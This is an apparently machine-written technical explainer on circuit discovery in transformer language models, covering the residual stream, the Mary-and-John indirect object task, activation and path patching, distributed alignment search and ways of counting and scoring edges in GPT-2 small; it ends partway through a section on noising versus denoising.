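# Circuit graphs in transformers: how a model's output is attributed to its internal components

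## Background: a transformer read as a graph

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given some text, it produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets the numbers inside it (the weights), and nobody specifies what they compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a model's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers hope this knowledge will help them predict and control models in unfamiliar situations, though Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether present methods are good enough for that.

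Researchers in this field often state their findings as graphs. The nodes are parts of the model, and an edge from one node to another means that the first part's output influences the second. The graph of a whole model is enormous. A circuit is a subgraph of it that researchers claim accounts for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence.

### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream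 a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions, and they do it with two separate calculations. One settles where the head looks. At position i, the head multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at i and at all earlier positions by a different matrix to get keys, then compares the query with each key. A better match at position j gives j a larger share of attention, A(i,j), and the shares add up to one. The other calculation settles what the head copies. It passes the vector at each position through a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, and adds up the results in proportion to the shares:

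output at i = Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_O W_V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call these two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Because of this split, a head in their one-layer models that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head copies the same information from "keep" whether it attends from "in" or from "at".

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a list of intermediate values, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream vector has entries. It then applies a nonlinear function to each value, which roughly keeps positive values and cuts off negative ones. A second matrix maps the list back to the size of the stream vector.

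After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

### Why the residual stream makes a graph natural

Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum. Write x₀ for the embedding, a(i,h) for the output of head h in layer i, and m(i) for the output of that layer's MLP. Then

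x_final = x₀ + Σᵢ Σₕ a(i,h) + Σᵢ m(i)

The input to any component can be unrolled in the same way. In a model with 12 heads per layer, the input to the third MLP is a sum of 39 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 36 heads and the outputs of two earlier MLPs. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) state the rule for turning such sums into a graph, which is that a component computing f(a + b) gets one edge from a and another from b. The third MLP therefore has 39 incoming edges. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the rule gives 158 nodes (counting the input and the output) and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count as separate targets.

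In a transformer, a head in the first layer can feed a head in the twelfth directly, whereas in a plain layered network its output would have to pass through every layer in between. The strength of such a link can be partly read from the weights. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output matrix of the earlier component by the input matrix of the later one and call the product a virtual weight. Heads typically work with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream, so two heads can easily use parts of it that do not overlap. An edge in the graph may therefore carry no signal, and most of the work in this field goes into finding the edges that do.

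The sum divides a component's input exactly, but not what the component does with that input. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input passes 5, and then outputs the excess. An input of 3 from one head and 4 from another gives an output of 2, while either head alone gives zero. There is no single right way to divide the 2 between the heads, and different methods of scoring edges divide it differently. Layer normalisation, which the equations above omit, is a smaller complication. It rescales the stream vector before each component reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole sum.

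### The Mary and John sentence

Most methods for finding circuits were first tested on the same task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang et al. chose this task because the sentence is natural English and a simple rule solves it: the answer is the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

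To study how a model uses a piece of information, researchers pair the original, clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs only in that information. They then measure the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. The logits in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Last clause of the prompt | Right answer | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Mary minus John |
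|---|---|---|---|---|
| John gave a drink to (clean) | Mary | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Bob gave a drink to (corrupted) | neither | 13.2 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Mary gave a drink to (corrupted) | John | 11.4 | 14.8 | −3.4 |

A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.5 means "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Bob" lowers the difference by 3.3, and a circuit for this task has to account for that drop. In activation patching, an experimenter copies one component's activation from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measures how much the logit difference changes.

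Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names across 100,000 sentences in GPT-2 small. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to tokens that were neither name. Subtracting the two logits removes whatever raises both names equally. This isolates the choice between Mary and John, but a circuit found this way may not explain why the model expects a name there at all. GPT-2 is still used for such work in 2026 because, as Chen and colleagues note, it is the only model that all the earlier circuit-finding methods support.

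The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components an experiment can find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt defines the task "to a large extent". For example, a component might detect only whether some name has occurred twice. Its output changes when "Bob" replaces "John", because no name then repeats, but stays the same when "Mary" does, because a name still repeats. An experimenter who used only the second replacement would miss this component. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated random ones, which removes the repetition but keeps the grammar of the sentence.

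### Neurons, features and superposition

Heads and whole MLPs are large parts, and each does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Neurons are smaller, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things too. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the problem with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Such neurons make a graph hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single edge between them stands for 25 different connections.

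The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, ideally one that stands for a single recognisable concept. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so extra features have to overlap, and reading one picks up interference from the others. The overlap does little harm if features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative number. A readout that cuts off negative values then recovers both almost perfectly, provided each is rare enough. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

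Toy networks exhibit superposition, so it occurs "in at least some situations" (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). Barez and colleagues still list superposition in large language models among the field's core hypotheses. Mixed neurons alone do not prove it, because Shi and colleagues show that features at right angles to each other also produce mixed neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons.

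Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its first layer turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, and its second rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction for each active feature. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few features active at once. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, but label each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it. The rebuilt vector loses some of the original's information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment that put the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder back into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

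A transcoder has nearly the same design as an autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to imitate the MLP's output. Its features replace the neurons that do the computing, whereas an autoencoder's features describe a vector that the model has already computed. Transcoders suit graphs well because their features bridge the MLP's nonlinear step, so the edges between features can be simple linear contributions. In the cross-layer version, each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. However, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing* that a model rebuilt from transcoder features, as in their own method, may use different mechanisms from the original.

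### What a circuit claim asserts

Olah and colleagues found their circuits in image models. Nodes were features, often single neurons, and edges were the weights between neighbouring layers. Their strongest example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Each one has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. They used this description to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

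Transformers needed a different treatment from image models because attention moves information along routes that depend on the text, and the residual stream connects distant layers. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mathematics for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, since they had had much less success with MLPs. A year later, Wang and colleagues analyzed all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Their graph was coarser than the one for image models because its nodes were attention heads instead of features.

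Researchers make two claims about a circuit, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that certain parts of the model matter. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that 26 heads, acting at particular token positions, do most of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. These head-position pairs are 1.1% of the total. Experimenters can check this claim by ablation, replacing the output of every other head with an average and seeing whether the logit difference remains.

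Wang and colleagues also claim that the heads carry out an algorithm that finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In their account, some heads detect the repeated "John", others steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the name still attended to. Ablation alone cannot establish this, so the researchers tested whether name movers copy by passing the vectors of many names through the heads' OV matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

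Parts of a model can matter to its output without being a step in the algorithm. Two of the 26 heads in the graph lower the score of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues could only guess that they keep the model from being overconfident. The graph leaves out the MLPs, although the model failed at the task when the team removed every MLP after the first layer. The graph therefore describes what the heads do while the MLPs are still running.

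Sharkey and colleagues separate finding the relevant parts of a model from describing what those parts do. Finding them follows a fairly standard procedure, but describing them depends on intuition and custom-made experiments. They complain that researchers have too often presented hypotheses from the second step as conclusions. Neither step shows that a circuit is the only one in the model that could do the job, and Chen and colleagues argue that each discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many.

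## What can be a node, and what an edge means

Before measuring any influence, a researcher has to decide which parts of the model are nodes and what an edge between two of them represents. These decisions change the size of the graph. GPT-2 small has 2,041 possible edges under one recent convention, 32,491 under a more common one, and about 593,000 on a typical IOI prompt if every token position gets its own nodes.

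### From whole layers to learned features

The coarsest node is a whole layer, or just its attention or MLP half. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the types of node in use and recommends layers mainly as a starting point. A model has so few layers that even a slow method can test them all. The result shows roughly where a computation happens, but not how, because a layer's output carries many features at once. Replacing that output also tends to disturb behaviour unrelated to the task.

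Attention heads are still few enough to list, and they show which token positions exchange information. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) follows a common convention that splits each head into four nodes. The query, key and value nodes each receive their own edges, and the output node sends edges onward. This separates two effects that a graph with one input per head would combine. An edge into the query or key node means that an earlier component affects which positions the head attends to, while an edge into the value node means that it affects what the head copies from them.

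Splitting a head doesn't separate the many jobs it does. Mueller and colleagues add that other heads may compensate when an experimenter ablates one, so a head can seem unimportant even though the model was using it.

A neuron's activation is a single number, which makes neurons the smallest units built into the model. Researchers can test neurons one by one, but a concept may be spread over several of them, and n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. Using features from autoencoders or transcoders as nodes avoids searching through those groups, but the resulting graph depends partly on how the researchers trained the autoencoder or transcoder. Researchers also disagree about whether these features make better nodes than neurons. Some features may not be single directions; for example, Mueller and colleagues mention models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

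### Directions found by supervised alignment

Unlike an autoencoder, distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from concepts the researcher has chosen. The researcher writes down an algorithm the model might be using, then, for each variable in the algorithm, searches the activations for a direction or subspace that plays the same role.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, motivate the method with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. Its two neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

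h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and it is always right. Suppose someone guesses that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, they run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If the guess were correct, the network would act as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false". The network does store the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal the inputs exactly, and swapping those works every time.

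In a real model nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it. It rotates the activation vectors from two runs, copies some coordinates from one to the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match what the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap. Researchers originally had to choose how many coordinates to copy, but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

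The name given to a node found this way can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues studied a model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. Using DAS, they found a subspace that perfectly matched the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer analysis, they found that the subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

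In MIB, Mueller and colleagues found DAS the best method overall for locating such variables. On easy science questions, they looked for a variable recording the right answer's position in the list of choices. Swapping the variable DAS located gave the predicted output 76% of the time in Gemma-2 and 74% in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, compared with 63% and 69% for swapping selected neurons. For a variable recording whether to carry the one in two-digit addition, even the best layer reached only 35% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1. These low scores are hard to interpret because the models may add without carrying, or DAS may have missed the variable.

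High scores can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing an activation along a learned direction can change the output even if that direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v. On prompt P, u is 4, and on prompt Q it is 0, but no later component reads u. Later components do read v, but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying either coordinate from P to Q therefore doesn't change the output. But copying only the part along the diagonal u = v does. That part of P's vector (4, 0) is (2, 2), so Q's vector changes from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and later components now read 2 for v instead of 0.

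Makelov and colleagues found such a direction by running DAS on an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the position of the names in the IOI sentence, although that layer contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the same information and passed further checks.

Copying the whole vector is a useful comparison, and it has no effect in the example with u and v. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector pushes the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess came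 from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input, the excess mostly disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore poor evidence that one direction is a better node than another.

More flexible maps make this problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that replacing the rotation with a sufficiently complex non-linear map gives near-perfect alignment even in models that can't do the task. Such a map can presumably learn the task itself.

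### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

Most circuit studies use heads and MLPs as nodes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives a formula for the number of edges. Number the blocks (layers) of GPT-2 small from 0 to 11. The heads in block b can read from 1 + 13b sources, namely the embedding plus 12 heads and one MLP from each earlier block. There are 12 heads with three inputs each, so they receive 36(1 + 13b) edges. The block's MLP can also read from the heads in its own block, which gives it 13 + 13b. The output reads from all 157 sources. In total:

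Σ_b [36(1 + 13b) + 13 + 13b] + 157 = 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

Changing only the number of inputs to attention gives very different totals:

| Inputs to attention | Edges into heads | Edges into MLPs | Edges into output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per block, shared by its heads | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |
| One per head | 10,440 | 1,014 | 157 | 11,611 |
| Three per head | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |

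The smallest total matches the figure in *Circuit Condensation* (2026). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 edges into heads from earlier heads and MLPs, with one input per head and the embedding left out. It then divides each edge among 64 directions, for a total of 658,944. Percentages therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the edges were counted. A circuit of 200 edges is 9.8% of the smallest graph in the table and 0.6% of the largest.

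The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. CodeLlama-13B, with 40 layers of 40 attention heads, has 3.88 million edges. If the nodes are neurons, GPT-2 small, with 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers, has about 623 million direct links between neurons in different layers. Replacing the neurons with eight times as many learned features per layer would give 64 times as many links, or about 40 billion. That is too many to test one at a time, so researchers estimate influence from gradients or include only the features active on a particular prompt.

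### Three meanings of an edge

Papers use the word "edge" for at least three different measurements. In the work of Bhaskar and colleagues, an edge is a connection that an experimenter can cut. Cutting the edge from j to i means that component i receives j's output from the corrupted prompt, while every other component still receives j's current output:

input to i = Σ (current outputs of j, for edges kept) + Σ (corrupted outputs of j, for edges cut)

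An edge's importance is the change in the model's output when that edge is altered. Since each component may now receive a different sum of earlier outputs, a single shared residual stream no longer works. Bhaskar and colleagues instead keep a list of all earlier outputs and add them up separately for each later component.

In an attribution graph, an edge is the linear contribution of one node to another's input. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs by replacing the MLPs with transcoders and holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. Each feature's input then becomes a sum with one term per earlier feature. The size of a term doesn't by itself show whether the connection matters to the output.

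Activation patching replaces a node's output for every later component that reads it, so it measures the node's combined effect through all routes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that this can't distinguish a head that writes to the logits directly from one that affects them through later components. Papers that use terms from causal mediation call this combined effect the node's indirect effect, and reserve "total effect" for the effect of changing the whole input.

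A small example shows how the three differ. Node A outputs 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Node B receives 2A and outputs the amount by which it exceeds 3, or 0 if there is no excess. The model's output is 3A − 2B. On the clean prompt, B is 8 − 3 = 5, so the model's output is 12 − 10 = 2.

| Measurement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear contribution of A to B's input | 2 × 4 | 8 |
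| Effect on the output of the connection from A to B | 2 with it, 12 with it cut | −10 |
| Effect of A on the output through all routes | 2 with A at 4, 0 with A at 0 | 2 |

A has two strong effects that nearly cancel, so someone who looked only at its total effect might think A is minor. The linear contribution shows that A strongly drives B, but not that B lowers the output.

The effects of cutting edges don't add up, either. Cutting the connection from B to the output also raises the output from 2 to 12. Cutting both connections still gives 12, because what B receives doesn't matter once the output no longer receives B's current value. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction of two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, and describes this kind of screening off as one source of interaction. Edges on parallel routes can also interact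 if a later component combines them non-linearly.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which nodes the graph contains. When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of one head on another, they included routes through MLPs, because only heads were nodes in their graph. If MLPs had been nodes, some of those effects would have counted as indirect.

### One node per component, or one per token position

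In the counts above, each component is a single node regardless of prompt length, so an edge belongs to the circuit at every token position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes when a method sums an edge's scores over positions. First, an edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5 and may be left out of the circuit. Second, a score of 10 at each of 15 positions adds up to 150, which ranks that edge above one that scores 100 at the only position where it matters.

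To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task twice, once letting scores with opposite signs cancel across positions and once preventing it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. A similar test for edges with many small scores found a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

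Their position-aware alternative gives each component a separate node at each position, and adds edges for the attention that links positions. The full graph for an IOI prompt then has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. The circuits found in it are smaller, however, because an edge can be kept at only the positions where it is needed. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", position-aware circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

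Prompts of different lengths are harder to compare by token position, since the token that holds "war" in one prompt may hold half of "Black Plague" in another. Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into the same ordered spans, such as the event and the start year, and add up the scores within each span. When they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to define the spans from the text alone, it put all four digits of the start year in one span, and the smaller circuits were less faithful than those based on human-designed spans. When its input also included which tokens most affected the studied model's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human design did, and the difference was no longer significant. The spans must still come in the same order in every prompt, so sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary" need separate graphs.

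Coarser nodes can also be specific to a token position. Guo and colleagues sum feature scores so that each node stands for one token at one layer. Their graphs show how evidence from a retrieved document reaches the answer, but not which concepts carry it.

### Scoring edges or whole paths

Even a precise edge score covers many routes. If B in the example above also fed another node C, then cutting the connection from A to B would change the output through both B and C. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for "isolating path effects"), score complete paths from the input to the output instead. To remove a path, they take the output of its first node away from the input of the second, and calculate how much the second node's output changes. They pass only that change to the third node, and so on:

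change at c = f_c(x_c + change at b) − f_c(x_c)

Here x_c is c's normal input and f_c is the function it computes. Every component off the path keeps its normal values.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Each block in GPT-2 small multiplies that number by 26, because a path can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. Twelve blocks give 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion paths, even if we treat each head as having one input and don't distinguish between token positions.

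Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the output and extend only those partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which is not always true. If two earlier components send a node large messages that cancel, the node's own output is small, and the search may drop the node along with the two strong paths through it. Using whole layers as nodes makes the search easier. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) builds a path one layer at a time and replaces the activations of all layers between those on the path with activations from a counterfactual prompt. This tests whether the path is enough to produce the answer. Removing the path would instead test whether the model depends on it.

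On the IOI task, path scoring recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) compared path scoring with edge-based methods by measuring how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. Path scoring tied for the best result on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. On Qwen-2.5, which has twice as many layers, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best edge-based methods and 0.72 for random circuits. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the larger model. The benchmark accepts only node and edge scores, so they had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths through it, which discards the routes that the method was designed to find.

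## Measuring influence by swapping activations

Activation patching measures a component's influence by experiment. It takes a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("… John gave a drink to") and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("… Mary gave a drink to") and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
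3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, turn the three logit differences (LD) into a score:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score. In the invented example given earlier, the logit difference was 3.5 for the clean prompt and −3.4 for the corrupted one. If patching one head raised the corrupted prompt's difference to −1.3, the head's score would be 2.1 / 6.9, or about 0.30. Researchers repeat the third run for every component they want to test.

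The score also has a causal meaning. Write M(x) for a component's activation on prompt x, and Y(x, m) for the logit difference when the model runs on x with that component held at m. For a pair of prompts x and x′, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the component's importance as

S = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Both terms use the same prompt x and differ only in the component's activation, so S is the component's indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect that passes through that component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the component's total effect because it measures the effect starting from the component instead of the prompt.

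Measuring the output by probability can hide components. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the originally correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probability, they missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer, but they detected both with the logit difference. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. The corrupted model favours the wrong name, so the damage may lower that name's score and look like a partial recovery.

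### Changing one connection

Activation patching measures a component's combined effect through all routes. In the earlier example, node A's effect of 2 was the sum of 12 through its direct connection to the output and −10 through node B. Path patching measures the effects through these routes separately in a real model.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test whether one head (the sender) influences another (the receiver). They first store all activations on the original prompt and on a second prompt. Next they run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs, and record the receiver's resulting query, key or value input. Finally they run the original prompt again, replacing only that input with the recorded one, and let everything after the receiver respond. Holding the other heads fixed prevents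 the sender's change from reaching the receiver through a third head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. They give each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream, this gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

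In a normal run, all four copies are the same prompt. An experimenter can test the claim that the path through both layers doesn't matter by setting x₃ to a different prompt and leaving the other three copies unchanged. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test the standard account of induction heads, which says that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They worked with a two-layer model and scored each set of paths from 0% (no better than assuming that the two induction heads don't matter) to 100% (the same loss as the full model on every example). The paths in the standard account scored 28.2%, so the account captured some of what these heads did but left out most of it. Adding paths for matching several tokens in a row, and for a general tendency to repeat earlier words, raised the score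 to 73.5%.

### The hand-built IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to build their IOI circuit, working backwards from the output. They took the replacement activations from their sentences with three unrelated names. When they patched each head's direct connection to the logits, five heads in the last three layers had large effects. Three of these, the name movers, raise the logit difference, and the other two lower it. They then found four heads that affect the name movers' queries. Patching connections into the values of those four identified heads that detect the repeated name, and patching connections into the keys of some of these identified heads that attend to the previous token.

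| Group | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
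| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, the positions or both. The results fit a simple formula, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

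logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals gave a measured difference of −3.16, so "John" now outscored "Mary" by about as much as "Mary" had outscored "John" before the reversal.

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the mean logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, and they reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. Their work was the most detailed account of a language model's behaviour at the time, but it took a lot of manual inspection. Activation patching alone wouldn't have been enough. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they detected just one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the other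 two names instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method they tried.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation usually needs only one prompt, because the experimenter can replace an activation with zero or with an average over many prompts. Resampling ablation instead uses the component's activation on another prompt, as activation patching does. The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. Suppose a head outputs 6 when the right answer is the first name in the sentence and 4 when it is the second. The next component subtracts 5, and a positive result counts as support for the first name.

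| Replacement for the head's output of 6 | Result after subtracting 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Zero | −5 | −6 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | −1 |
| Value from a prompt with the other answer (4) | −1 | −2 |

The head seems six times as important with zero ablation as with mean ablation. Most of that difference comes from removing the constant 5, which carries no information about the names, though the next component depends on it. Wang and colleagues suspected an effect like this when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and used mean ablation instead.

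Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes the information that varies across those prompts but keeps what they share. A mean over IOI sentences would still encode that a name repeats, so Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names instead. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

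An average can still be unlike any activation the model produces. For example, no prompt makes the head in the table output 5. Resampling avoids this problem for the component it replaces, but the result depends on the other prompt. McGrath and colleagues found that results varied so much between replacements that they averaged over 15 prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend paired prompts over zeros and means, because an experimenter can then change one fact and keep the rest. However, paired prompts don't reveal components that respond to the shared facts.

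Some experimenters corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of a key word instead of replacing the word. This can break parts of the model that would otherwise work. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name on clean prompts. With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values fully recovered the clean behaviour when the corruption was a swapped name (a score of 1.04), but recovered only about half of it with noise (0.49). Noise also gave a much stronger impression that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers, where the peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words.

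Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that seem to matter only when tested with noise. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Noise in the input to one head reduced this to 82.5%, and noise in the input to the other reduced it to 83.9%. Activations from a prompt with a different number left it at about 88%. They speculate that the heads detect that the word before the hyphen is a number. If so, both measurements are correct, but only noise tests whether the model uses this information, because it stays the same when one number replaces another.

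### Breaking a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

The three-run procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising instead puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

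Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that combines two inputs, A and B. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Rule for C | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0: the output breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0: nothing changes |
| A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1: nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1: the output recovers |

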